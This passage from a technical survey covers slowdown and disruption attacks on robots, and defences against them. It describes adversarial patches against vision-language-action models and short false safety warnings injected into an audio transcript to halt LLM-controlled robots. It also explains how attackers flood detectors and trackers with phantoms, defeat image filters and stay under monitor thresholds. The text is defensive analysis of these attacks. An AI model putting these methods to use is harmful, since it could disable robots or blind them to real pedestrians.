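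A printed pattern can disrupt a physical VLA robot, but in the published attack the robot keeps moving and does the wrong thing, which violates integrity rather than availability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a patch from the first frames of a task and left it in the robot's view. Using 40 frames, they made 72 to 90% of simulated task attempts fail, and they also tested the attack on real robots. The patch diverts the model from the target object and makes the arm's path irregular.

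A freeze is also harder to spot than a late answer. A deadline monitor would not detect it, because the model answers on time, and an operator could mistake the frozen robot for one that has finished its task.

### False alarms in a few words

An attacker can also give a language-controlled robot a plausible reason to stop. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) used safety warnings of one to five words. The attacker needs only a way to get the words into the transcript of what the robot hears, such as a cheap loudspeaker nearby, and doesn't need to know anything about the model.

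The researchers simulated a household robot controlled by one of four VLMs. For each decision, the model received a generated image of a room, the conversation so far, the current task and the audio transcript. It then chose one of 25 actions, including stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the six most effective warnings led to a complete stop.

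| Model | One warning | Same warning twice | Two different warnings | Three different warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6 | 69.4 | 96.7 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.0 | 45.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.3 | 35.8 | 65.8 | 79.2 |

Different warnings worked better than the same warning repeated, probably because the models treated them as independent evidence of one emergency. The paper's tables show that the maximum of 98.3% came from three different warnings at a single decision, although its introduction attributes that figure to longer conversations. The highest rate in longer conversations was 87.0%.

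These figures depend on the choice of warnings. When the researchers averaged over all 15 warnings and all the system prompts they tested, a single warning on the audio channel stopped the models in only 5 to 14% of trials. Direct commands to stop were generally the most effective. Reports of a fault inside the motor worked better than reports of a spill on the floor, which the model could look for in the image.

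Qwen3-VL stopped in 13.8% of trials, and a version with most of its safety training removed stopped about as often, in 14.5%. In this model at least, the weakness seems to come from its general tendency to follow instructions.

### Ignoring false alarms means ignoring real ones

Steinberg and Gal compared an ordinary system prompt with six that told the model to be more careful about audio. With the ordinary prompt, the five strongest warnings stopped the robot in 67.6% of trials on average. Requiring three consistent signals within five seconds reduced this to 9.1%, and telling the model to ignore audio warnings reduced it to 11.7%. Telling the model to obey only registered voices reduced it only to 57.8%, because the model receives a transcript that does not identify the speaker.

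An attack could disrupt the robot's work without stopping it completely. When instructed to ignore audio, Qwen3-VL stopped in 10% of trials but spent its turn acknowledging the warning in another 88%. It sometimes did this without an attack too, so by the paper's calculation the attack accounts for about 32 percentage points of the disruption. The same instruction also made all four models disregard genuine hazard warnings, responding to fewer than 7% of them.

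The conflict follows from the information that the model has. If a real and a false warning produce the same words and the same image, the model will stop equally often for both, and any instruction that makes it ignore one will make it ignore the other. Stopping is often the better choice even when most warnings are false. Let $q$ be the probability that a warning is real, $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of an unnecessary stop and $C_{\text{harm}}$ the cost of ignoring a real hazard. Stopping costs less on average if

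$$q > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{harm}}}$$

If an injury is considered 999 times as bad as a stop, the robot should stop whenever more than one warning in a thousand is real. An attacker can therefore cause many unnecessary stops before it becomes reasonable to ignore the warnings.

Additional information can resolve the conflict. A temperature sensor can check a claim about the motor, and software can verify a speaker's voice before it converts the speech to text. The researchers recommend voice checks and safety hardware that works independently of the language model, but they tested neither of these, nor any physical robot.

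The loudspeaker version of the attack is a limited threat, because anyone close enough to use it could also block the robot's path or unplug it. A compromised speech-recognition service would be more serious, since it could stop a whole fleet at once.

### Finding out why a robot is not moving

An engineer with a motionless robot can start with the commands sent to its motors. If the commands call for movement and the wheels stay still, the fault is probably in the motors, the brakes or a separate safety system. If the commands are late or missing, the next step is to find the first stage that took longer than usual. For a stage that runs on one CPU core, the time is

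$$t = w + \frac{nk}{f}$$

where $w$ is the time spent waiting to run, $n$ the number of instructions, $k$ the average number of clock cycles per instruction and $f$ the clock speed. An expensive input increases $n$. Competition for cache or memory increases $k$, and overheating lowers $f$. A message flood mainly increases $w$.

Suppose a tracker update normally runs 10 million instructions at one cycle each on a 2-gigahertz core, which takes 5 milliseconds. The update takes 50 milliseconds if phantom objects raise the instruction count tenfold or if a competing program raises the cycles per instruction tenfold. An ordinary load meter shows a busy core in both cases, because it counts a core waiting for memory as busy. The processor's built-in counters for instructions, cycles and cache misses can tell the two cases apart.

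A load meter can also mislead because load and delay can have separate causes. *Wire-Level Interrupt-to-Decision Latency of On-Sensor MLC versus Host Inference* (2026) timed how quickly a Jetson Orin Nano reacted to a motion sensor. Heavy CPU load raised its power consumption but left the reaction time unchanged. Competing traffic on the sensor's data connection raised the reaction time by 78%, although this added only a quarter of a millisecond.

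| Cause | Inference time | Message queue | Processor and memory | Action output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive input | Long | Grows if frames wait; normal arrival rate | More instructions or GPU work | Late |
| Competing program | Long | Grows if frames wait; normal arrival rate | More cycles per instruction, more memory traffic | Late |
| Message flood | Often normal once it starts | Full; very high arrival rate | High load from handling messages | Late or missing |
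| Freezing image | Normal or short | Normal | Normal | Inaction, whatever the instruction |
| False warning | Usually normal | Normal | Normal | Stop, alert or acknowledgement |

Replaying the recorded input on an idle robot of the same type helps show whether the input caused the delay. If the idle robot also processes it slowly, the input itself requires too much computation. If it runs at normal speed, the delay came from the original robot's hardware or messages. For a tracker, the recording has to include at least the preceding second, because one frame does not recreate the pool of false tracks.

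Replay also helps when the model responded on time but its output kept the robot still. If the robot moves again when given a fresh image of the same scene, the original image is suspect. If it moves again when a warning is removed from the transcript, the warning caused the stop. The warning may still have been true, so someone has to inspect the robot and its surroundings before restarting it.

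## Limiting the work done in each step

Phantom boxes, false tracks and unnecessary tokens all slow a robot by giving one step too many items to process. A designer can respond with a cap, a fixed limit on the number of items. The argument for caps makes three claims:

1. The attacker has to inflate a number, such as the count of boxes, tracks or tokens.
2. A limit applied before the expensive step bounds the work in that step.
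3. The limit works even if the software cannot tell an attack from a busy scene.

Gu and colleagues call a limit on the work done in each step a work budget, and suggest it as a defence for both perception systems and language models. Many attacks inflate a number that can be capped, but caps do not help against those that don't, such as freezing images, false warnings and programs that block the shared cache.

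### Where the limit has to go

An admission cap limits how many items enter a step, and an emission cap limits how many results leave it. The limit on final detections in *Latency NMS Attacks* is an emission cap. It doesn't limit how many candidates enter non-maximum suppression (NMS), which may still make 180 million comparisons when 19,000 candidates reach it.

If the software instead keeps only the 1,000 most confident candidates, NMS needs at most about 500,000 comparisons. In Ultralytics, a designer can set this limit by lowering `max_nms` from its default of 30,000.

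An emission cap would also save work if NMS stopped as soon as it had enough boxes, but Gu and colleagues point out that the NMS routine Ultralytics uses does not stop early. NMS compares each box it keeps with the remaining candidates, so stopping at 300 boxes from 19,000 candidates would limit it to 300 × 19,000 = 5.7 million comparisons.

An admission cap also leaves some work unbounded, because the software has to sort all the candidates to find the best 1,000, but sorting 19,000 boxes takes far less work than comparing every pair. Gu and colleagues found no published measurements of how a limit on candidates changes NMS time under attack. The direct measurements come from trackers, so the case for admission caps in NMS is based on arithmetic.

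### Token limits and requests for brevity

In text generation, limiting the number of tokens in the answer also limits the computation used to generate it, because each token requires one round of computation. The limit does not bound the time needed to process the input before generation starts.

The limit is a guarantee only if the surrounding software enforces it by stopping the model. Other methods only encourage short answers. Gu and colleagues describe prompting the model to reason concisely, which shortened answers by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights, reduced the reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225. Both methods save time on ordinary questions but don't set a maximum length. In the scene-text experiments by Han and colleagues, the attacker's signs produced long answers even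 though the instructions called for a one-sentence decision.

A third method, Conformal Thinking, stops the reasoning when a statistical rule indicates that continuing is unlikely to help. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the inputs, which an attacker may be able to violate.

An enforced limit can also cut off a useful answer. If a planner reasons before naming its action, a limit of 64 tokens may stop it before it names one. The designer can end the reasoning earlier to leave tokens for the action, but the action may then be worse. The limit is also harder to choose for a planner than for a detector. A road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, but a designer cannot know in advance how much reasoning the next situation will need.

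### Time limits and constant-time code

A time limit stops the work after a set time, whatever caused the delay. The result is then missing or incomplete, so the robot needs a safe way to continue without it.

The effect of a time limit also depends on when the software checks the clock. In Ultralytics, reaching the limit makes NMS skip the remaining images in a batch, so the limit would not shorten NMS on a robot that processes one image at a time.

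Constant-time code is meant to take the same time for every input. Researchers have suggested it for NMS because an attacker can learn about an image from how long NMS takes. *TrackShield* reports that their released code contains the timing attack but no constant-time NMS.

Constant-time code has to take as long on every image as on the most demanding one it accepts. Without a cap on candidates, a constant-time version of NMS in the Groundswell test would need at least 30.7 milliseconds per image instead of the usual 1.7, so the robot would always be as slow as it is under attack. A cap would shorten that time, but heat and competition for memory could still make it vary.

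### Choosing the number

A cap has to be low enough for the robot to meet its deadline and high enough for ordinary scenes. If a step needs a fixed time $c_0$ plus $c$ for each item, the highest cap that meets the deadline is

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{D - T_{\text{other}} - c_0}{c} \right\rfloor$$

where $D$ is the deadline, $T_{\text{other}}$ is the time that all the other steps need, and the brackets mean rounding down. The lowest reasonable cap is the 99th percentile of the item count in ordinary use, the number that 99% of frames do not exceed.

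*TrackFlood* reports that ByteTrack, running on a Jetson AGX Orin, took 3.06 milliseconds with an average of 22.8 detections from RT-DETR and 6.80 milliseconds with an average of 65.4. A straight line through these two points gives about 0.088 milliseconds per detection plus a fixed 1.06 milliseconds.

Suppose the deadline is 33 milliseconds and the other steps need 24. The tracker then has 9 milliseconds, enough for 90 detections. If 99% of ordinary frames contain at most 40 detections, any cap from 40 to 90 meets the deadline without dropping detections from those frames. A cap of 40 limits tracking to about 4.6 milliseconds, while a cap of 90 loses fewer real objects in an unusually large crowd.

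If the other steps take 30 milliseconds, the tracker can process only 22 detections, fewer than the average ordinary frame contains. No cap can then both meet the deadline and accommodate ordinary frames. The designer has to use a faster computer or a smaller model, or slow the robot enough to allow a longer deadline.

This calculation is only a starting point because it uses average times, and the processing time per detection can rise as false tracks build up. The designer should therefore time the tracker at the chosen cap with a full pool of tracks.

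A limit set at the 99th percentile is also less safe than it sounds. At 30 frames a second, 1% of frames is one frame every 3.3 seconds on average, but the frames that exceed the limit tend to come together because a crowd stays in view. A robot could lose track of real pedestrians for several seconds. A percentile measured on quiet streets would also be too low for a market day.

### Caps inside the tracker

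*TrackShield* applies admission caps to each of ByteTrack's three rounds of matching. The researchers set them 1% above the 99th percentile for clean frames and rounded up. In the main test, the rounds admitted at most 24 tracks and 20 detections, 4 tracks and 19 detections, and 2 tracks and 4 detections. The tracker therefore compares at most

$$24 \times 20 + 4 \times 19 + 2 \times 4 = 564$$

pairs per frame, however many phantoms the attacker creates.

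A monitor also checks the size and growth of the pool, the number of unmatched detections and the share of items matched. When these values look unusual, the tracker accepts at most 15 new tracks per frame. If at least three of the last five frames look unusual, the tracker also deletes any track that meets two of three conditions: it is very new, it has few matches or its confidence is low.

The researchers tested these measures against SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin. The table gives the results for one video.

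| Condition | Average tracks in the pool | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attacked, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attacked, monitor's measures only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
| Attacked, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attacked, full defence | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps alone cut tracking time by 91%, but most frames were still late. The pipeline took roughly 40 milliseconds to process a clean frame, mostly because of the detector, and with caps alone it took 30% longer under attack. The average frame was therefore just over the 50-millisecond limit, so pruning brought nearly all frames under it by saving a few milliseconds.

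The average of 12.62 milliseconds would probably rise in a longer attack. The caps exclude surplus tracks from matching but leave them in memory, and in the tested software many of these tracks never expired. The tracker therefore had to predict and sort a growing number of tracks. The limit of 564 bounds the number of comparisons but not the tracker's total running time.

Pruning keeps the pool small, but once it starts, it deletes every new track, including those of real pedestrians, because new tracks are young and have few matches. With the full defence, the tracker missed 12,047 of the 12,075 real boxes in the attacked video, compared with 8,263 without any defence. A version that spared tracks in their first frame still missed more than 95%, so pruning is not the only cause. The researchers present TrackShield as a way to keep the tracker responsive so that other software has a chance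 to react, and do not claim that it restores tracking.

The defence degrades tracking much less when there is no attack. Tracking accuracy (MOTA) fell from 57.57% to 56.51%, and tracking took about a millisecond longer. In the accuracy test, at least one cap removed something from 11.2% of clean frames, partly because each of the six caps has its own 1% of frames above the limit. When the researchers made the monitor too sensitive, accuracy on clean video fell to 17.43%.

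These drawbacks may be greater on a working robot. The researchers calibrated the caps on clean frames from the same video they used for the test, and a delivery robot cannot do this for a street it has not yet filmed.

On six of seven videos, the full defence made tracking under attack 23 to 27 times faster. On the seventh, the attack slowed the pipeline by only a few per cent, but the defence still reduced the pool to 4 tracks, compared with 41.5 in the clean video.

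The caps do not shorten steps that run before them. In the test with BoT-SORT, *TrackShield* reduced the average time per frame from 26.65 seconds to 10.94, but the appearance network, which runs before matching begins, still took about 10.85 seconds of the remaining time.

### A cap between the detector and the tracker

*TrackFlood* tests a simpler defence that limits the number of detections before they reach the tracker or any appearance network. The defence keeps only the most confident detections, up to a fixed number. Another version divides the image into regions and sets a limit for each. The table shows the results with ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin.

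| Detector | Limit | Detections kept on clean images | Pipeline slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| RT-DETR | 3 per region | 33% | 1.04× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 15 | 100% | 1.16× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |
| YOLO26 | 3 per region | 88% | 1.09× |

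On RT-DETR, the setting that almost restored normal speed kept only 42% of the detections on clean images. That loss outweighs the benefit in this test, because the attack slowed the pipeline by just 8% and caused no missed deadlines. The researchers did not test the defence against their stronger attack, which did cause missed deadlines and might have justified a strict cap.

The percentages include both correct and incorrect detections. Some of the discarded boxes may have been low-confidence mistakes, so the robot may lose fewer than 58% of the real objects. The paper does not measure tracking accuracy with the cap, so the actual loss is unknown.

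Per-region limits are meant to stop an attacker from scattering phantoms across the image. On RT-DETR, the limit of three per region kept fewer clean detections than the overall limit of ten and allowed a larger slowdown, probably because phantoms filled the allowance in regions that are normally empty. Such a limit also works badly for real crowds, because pedestrians waiting at a crossing stand close together and the fourth one in a region would be lost.

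This defence does not limit the number of tracks in memory, so false tracks can still build up from frame to frame. Both papers describe a cap before the tracker and caps inside it as complementary, but neither tests the two together. Zonghua Gu is the first author of both papers and of the survey that recommends work budgets, so the main evidence for caps in trackers still needs independent confirmation.

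### Phantoms that take the places of real objects

A cap on work applies equally to real and false items, so it does not depend on recognising an attack. A detection system does, and an attacker can learn to exploit its mistakes. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on reasoning models that evaded three detection systems more than 98% of the time.

Software that caps the number of items still has to choose which ones to admit, and it usually picks those with the highest confidence scores. Suppose the tracker admits at most 20 detections and the scene contains 12 pedestrians with scores between 0.6 and 0.9. If the attacker adds 20 phantom detections with scores of 0.95, the tracker receives only phantoms. The robot meets its deadline but has no record of any pedestrian in that frame, so the attack now compromises integrity instead of availability.

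*TrackFlood* acknowledges that an attacker who knows the cap could do this, but does not test it. When *TrackShield* chooses among tracks, it favours those with the longest run of matches, so a pedestrian it has followed for some time takes priority over a new phantom. However, it still ranks detections by confidence, so phantoms could push out the pedestrian's current detection and leave the old track with nothing to match. *TrackFlood* does not test an attack designed to exploit these rules either.

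### Caps that add up to a late robot

A set of caps can also fail even when each cap works as intended. The table shows an example robot with a 33-millisecond deadline.

| Step | Ordinary time | Longest time with its cap |
|---|---|---|
| Detector network | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| NMS | 2 ms | 8 ms |
| Tracker | 3 ms | 9 ms |
| Planner | 4 ms | 7 ms |
| Total | 23 ms | 38 ms |

If an attack pushes only one of these steps to its limit, the robot finishes within 29 milliseconds. If it pushes NMS, the tracker and the planner to their limits together, the robot misses its deadline by 5 milliseconds. The designer therefore has to set the caps so that the robot meets its deadline even when every step reaches its limit. Alternatively, the software can monitor the time left in each frame and tighten the later caps when an earlier step runs long. Gu and colleagues found no research showing that a defence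 bounds an attack across several steps through to the system's final outcome.

An attacker can also choose which branch of a system to overload. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, studied systems in which one model's output determines which model runs next. In their traffic-monitoring example, a detector sends images of people to face recognition and images of cars to a number-plate reader. The number-plate reader needs about 32 times as much computation per item, so the attack makes the detector report cars that aren't there.

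They tested several common limits in a version with fully trained models. This version ran on a server with a desktop GPU and processed only about one image every two seconds even without an attack, so its timings are a poor guide to timings on a robot. The table shows the results for ten images.

| Condition | Images per second | Plate requests processed | Plate requests discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
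| Clean | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attacked, no limits | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Higher threshold, batches of 16 | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Batches of 16, queue limit of 100 | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| Higher threshold, batches of 16, queue limit of 100 | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

Raising the confidence threshold helped little because most of the phantoms had high scores. Processing requests in batches reduced the work for each one but not their number. Only the queue limit restored much of the speed, and it did so by discarding requests. Across three configurations, the system regained 50 to 69% of its normal speed and discarded 96.1 to 96.7% of the plate requests.

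Li and colleagues conclude that such a system would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles during an attack, but their experiment does not measure this. All ten images contained the attack, and the clean versions had produced only six plate requests, so nearly all the requests the queue discarded came from phantom detections. The researchers also tested mixtures of clean and attacked images, but without the queue limit. The number of real cars the system would miss depends on how often they arrive while the queue is full.

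A queue limit is also a crude admission cap, because it drops whatever arrives when the queue is full. Li and colleagues propose a separate budget for each branch, based on its share of the work in ordinary traffic, but did not test one. Clean images produced fewer than one plate request each, so even a generous limit of ten per image would have reduced the 9,315 requests to at most 100, though the software would still have had to tell the real cars from the phantoms.

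## Training, filtering and monitoring against slowdown

A cap on the number of detected objects limits the work that phantom objects cause, but phantoms may take the places of real objects. Designers can also retrain the model or filter the image to try to prevent phantoms, or monitor the computation for signs of an attack. These defences make inputs that slow the model rarer or easier to notice, but none guarantees that the robot will process a frame on time.

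### Teaching a detector to ignore phantoms

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has altered. The standard form solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct labels and $\delta$ for pixel changes of at most $\epsilon$. The software first searches for the changes that raise the error $L$ the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered images.

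To prevent slowdown, $L$ has to rise when NMS gets more work. Running time itself is a poor choice, because training must calculate how a tiny change in each weight affects $L$, and the running time hardly changes until another box crosses the confidence threshold. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang and colleagues use the objectness loss instead. YOLOv5 gives every box an objectness score $C_i$ between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all. The loss is

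$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log C_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-C_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a box that should contain an object and 0 for background. A background box with a score of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3. An attack that fills the background with confident boxes therefore raises this loss along with the NMS time.

To check the substitute, the researchers compared the detector's outputs under the Overload attack with those under an attack on the objectness loss. The similarity was mostly between 0.875 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For an attack on the classification loss, it was between 0 and 0.2. The method also works on YOLOv8, which has no separate objectness score but includes that information in its class scores.

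### Background first, up to the board's capacity

Phantoms arise mostly in the background because turning a patch of road or sky into an object takes a smaller pixel change than creating another box on a real car. When Wang and colleagues followed attacks step by step, the first phantoms appeared in the background, often in the plain border that the software adds to make an image square. The surroundings also affect which phantoms are easy to produce. Attacks produced more phantom cars than boats on a racing track, and the reverse on a beach.

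The training therefore concentrates on the background. A mask over each real object keeps the pixel changes away from it, so the training does less harm to the detector's ability to recognize real objects. Larger masks gave better accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under attack was highest when the masks were slightly smaller than the objects.

The target for the training comes from the robot's computer. Let $R$ be the time left for NMS after the network has run. Solving the researchers' timing formula for the number of candidates gives

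$$n_{\max} = \frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2} + \frac{4\alpha R}{S}} - \frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

where $S$ is again the speed of the overlap calculations, $B$ the rate of data transfer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measured constants. (The version printed in the paper has a minus sign under the root and lacks the last term, so it does not follow from the timing formula.) If data transfer takes negligible time, $n_{\max}$ grows with the square root of $R$, so a board with four times as much time left can process only twice as many candidates.

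Training continues with smaller masks until attacked images produce fewer than $n_{\max}$ candidates on average. Individual frames can still exceed $n_{\max}$. For example, if $n_{\max}$ is 7,000 and half the images produce 2,000 candidates while the other half produce 10,000, the average of 6,000 meets the target, but half the frames are late.

### Faster under attack, less accurate every day

On a Jetson Orin NX, the training raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second, or from about 77 to 23 milliseconds per image. The table shows times in milliseconds per image from a separate test, which used the Overload attack and models compiled with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up inference.

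| Detector and board | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| YOLOv5s, Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| YOLOv8s, Orin NX | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv8s, Xavier NX | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 40.3 |

YOLOv5s benefits greatly, but YOLOv8s, which outputs a third as many boxes, gains less than 6 milliseconds. That gain does not change whether YOLOv8s meets a 33-millisecond deadline on either board.

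The drawback is that the detector's accuracy on clean images falls. The next table gives YOLOv5s's mAP50, a common score that counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the real object's box by at least half.

| Image collection | Standard, clean | Retrained, clean | Standard, Overload | Retrained, Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, everyday photographs | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
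| COCO, everyday photographs | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| BDD, driving scenes | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the drop of 4.4 points on PASCAL VOC. On driving scenes, which are closer to what an outdoor robot encounters, the score fell by 16.1 points, nearly a third of its original value. This loss affects every frame, even if nobody attacks the robot, whereas a well-chosen cap affects only unusually busy frames.

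The tests used three published attacks, none of them designed to defeat the retrained detector. Stronger attacks did more damage. On PASCAL VOC, the retrained detector's score under Overload fell from 68.4 to 53.3 as the researchers raised the attack's strength on their scale from 30 to 70, the highest value they tried.

Adversarial training has had mixed results against slowdown attacks on early-exit networks. In *A Panda?* (2020), which introduced the DeepSloth attack, neither standard adversarial training nor a simple adaptation of it to slowdown was enough to prevent the attack. Gu and colleagues report that a later method for a language model with early exits did better. It reduced the average exit under attack from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, about the normal level, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points.

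### Filtering the image first

An input filter alters every image before the model runs, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern while keeping the scene recognisable. The model doesn't need retraining. Gu and colleagues report that one such filter, adaptive resizing, cut NMS time by 90.18% on an attacked YOLOv5 model.

Resizing the image can help because it blends neighbouring pixels, which may spoil a pattern the attacker computed for the original ones. If the detector then runs on the smaller image, it also outputs fewer boxes. At 320 by 320 pixels, YOLOv5 produces 6,300 boxes instead of 25,200, so NMS needs at most a sixteenth as many comparisons. However, a distant pedestrian also covers fewer pixels and becomes easier to miss.

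Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DefQ*, filter by frequency to protect early-exit networks. Their method builds on JPEG compression, which divides an image into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth gradients to fine texture. JPEG then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step $q$:

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{c}{q}\right)$$

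With a rounding step of 10, an edge of strength 47 becomes 50, while a faint added pattern of strength 3 becomes 0. DefQ sets the steps based on the frequencies where DeepSloth's changes are concentrated, and it can run in the camera's existing JPEG stage. Gu and colleagues report that it restored the rate of early exits to at least 85% on three networks.

Rounding also makes the attacker's calculation harder. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the attacker cannot tell which pixels to change. Qiu and colleagues therefore conjectured that such filters would withstand an attacker who knew about them.

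### Twelve filters against an attacker who knows them

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on a confidence gate, which sends images from a device to a server when the device's model is uncertain about them. They tried twelve filter settings on 1,000 small images. Nine were JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random noise at three levels each. The other three were a median filter (which smooths out isolated pixels), random resizing with padding, and reduced colour depth combined with median filtering.

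The filters were weak even against an attacker who did not know about them. Without a filter, the attack sent nearly every image to the server. The best filter, strong JPEG compression, lowered that share only to 85.6%. Random resizing and the combined filter left it at 91 to 93%.

The researchers then adapted the attack to each filter. For JPEG and other filters that block the calculation of pixel changes, they applied the real filter to the image but calculated the next changes as if the filter had altered nothing. For random filters, they averaged over eight random versions at each step. Every adapted attack sent at least 99.8% of the images to the server.

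The strongest filter settings also reduced the small model's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 percentage points. They degraded the images, which made the model less certain and raised the share sent to the server by up to 7.5 points, causing a mild form of the slowdown the filters are meant to prevent.

DefQ was not among the twelve and protects a different mechanism, so the test refutes the general conjecture but not DefQ's measured result. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, sixteen times what was enough without a filter, so a filter might still stop much fainter changes. The attacker also had full knowledge of the model and altered the digital images directly. A person with a printed pattern would have neither advantage. In the re-test of NMS attacks by Monteuuis and colleagues, two filters brought the number of final detections close to normal, but none of the attacks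 was designed to account for the filters.

Some inputs that take a lot of time or energy to process contain nothing for a filter to remove. In the GateDrain study, nearly half of the ordinary images went to the server without any attack. An attacker who can choose the images could submit those, or try ordinary images at random, with a more than 99% chance of finding within eight tries one that goes to the server.

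### What a monitor can measure

A monitor raises an alarm when a measured quantity leaves its usual range. One quantity that might reveal sponge inputs is activation density, the share of nonzero values inside a network. Müller and Quiring's measurements suggest that it would work badly, because some ordinary photographs produced about the same density as sponge images. A threshold low enough to detect the sponge images would also flag clear skies and blank walls. Müller and Quiring point out that a defender could easily notice the same image arriving repeatedly, but a parked robot's camera delivers nearly identical images all day, so this check could also raise false alarms.

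The number of candidate boxes is a much clearer signal, because an attack like the one by Chen and colleagues produces thousands of them instead of the usual hundred or so. An attacker who stays within a few hundred boxes to avoid detection causes almost no delay in NMS. The number of active tracks also needs monitoring, because a few extra boxes per frame can look like a busy street while false tracks build up in the tracker.

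Software can count tokens as a model writes text and raise an alarm when an answer runs unusually long. A threshold of 60 tokens would suit a planner that normally answers in 20, but a model that reasons at length before answering has no such narrow range. Repetition, as in ChronoPatch's attacked answers, is another sign of an attack, but checking for it would not catch an attack that produces varied reasoning, as the scene-text attack does.

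A timer measures delay directly, so it can catch slowdowns that the other monitors miss, such as those caused by competing programs. However, it cannot identify the cause, and it raises the alarm only after the delay has occurred. An attacker can also keep the delay just below the alarm threshold. If a pipeline normally takes 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 30, an attack can add 9 milliseconds to every frame unnoticed. The robot still meets a 33-millisecond deadline, but it uses more energy, runs hotter and has only 4 milliseconds left to absorb any further delay.

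### Mostly false alarms

Attacks are rare and cameras produce many frames, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of frames under attack, $d$ the share of attacked frames that the monitor flags and $f$ the share of ordinary frames that it flags by mistake.

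Suppose a robot's camera runs at 30 frames a second and the robot suffers one ten-second attack in 1,000 hours of work. The camera then records 108 million frames, of which 300 are attacked. A monitor that catches 99% of attacked frames ($d = 99\%$) and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones ($f = 0.1\%$) flags 297 attacked frames and about 108,000 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in 365 is real. It raises a false alarm about every 33 seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one ordinary frame in 364,000.

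Requiring several suspicious frames in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, because consecutive frames look alike. A blank wall that triggers the monitor once will trigger it for as long as the robot faces the wall. Five consecutive false alarms would almost never occur if errors were independent, but if they came in one-second runs of 30 frames, the robot would still have 3.6 false incidents an hour, or 3,600 for each real attack.

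A rate of 108 false alarms an hour is acceptable if each alarm only saves a recording, but not if it deletes tracks or stops the robot. An attacker could also deliberately trigger an alarm that does either of these.

### When the slowdown is already in the model

When an attacker plants the slowdown during training or in the stored weights, the images that slow the model are ordinary ones, so filters and input monitors detect nothing unusual in them. A monitor of density or running time may also miss the problem if the manufacturer sets its normal range by measuring the poisoned model. The manufacturer would need a trusted model of the same design for comparison. A checksum, a short code computed from the model file, reveals changes made after delivery but not earlier poisoning.

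One possible repair is pruning, which removes the weights or artificial neurons that contribute least to a network's answers. On a chip that skips multiplications when either number is zero, the work is roughly proportional to the share of nonzero activations times the share of remaining weights. If poisoning raises the share of nonzero activations from 60% to 95%, removing half the weights cuts the work to about 48% of what it would be with no multiplications skipped, which is below the clean model's 60% before pruning. But the same pruning would cut the clean model's work to 30%, so the poisoned network would still do about 1.6 times as much work as the clean one.

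Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, tested pruning on small networks that recognise human activities from motion sensors. They removed 10 to 50% of the weights or neurons after poisoned training. Removing 10% of the neurons clearly reduced energy use and delay while keeping accuracy similar. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy. Removing individual weights preserved accuracy better than removing whole neurons and reduced delay more.

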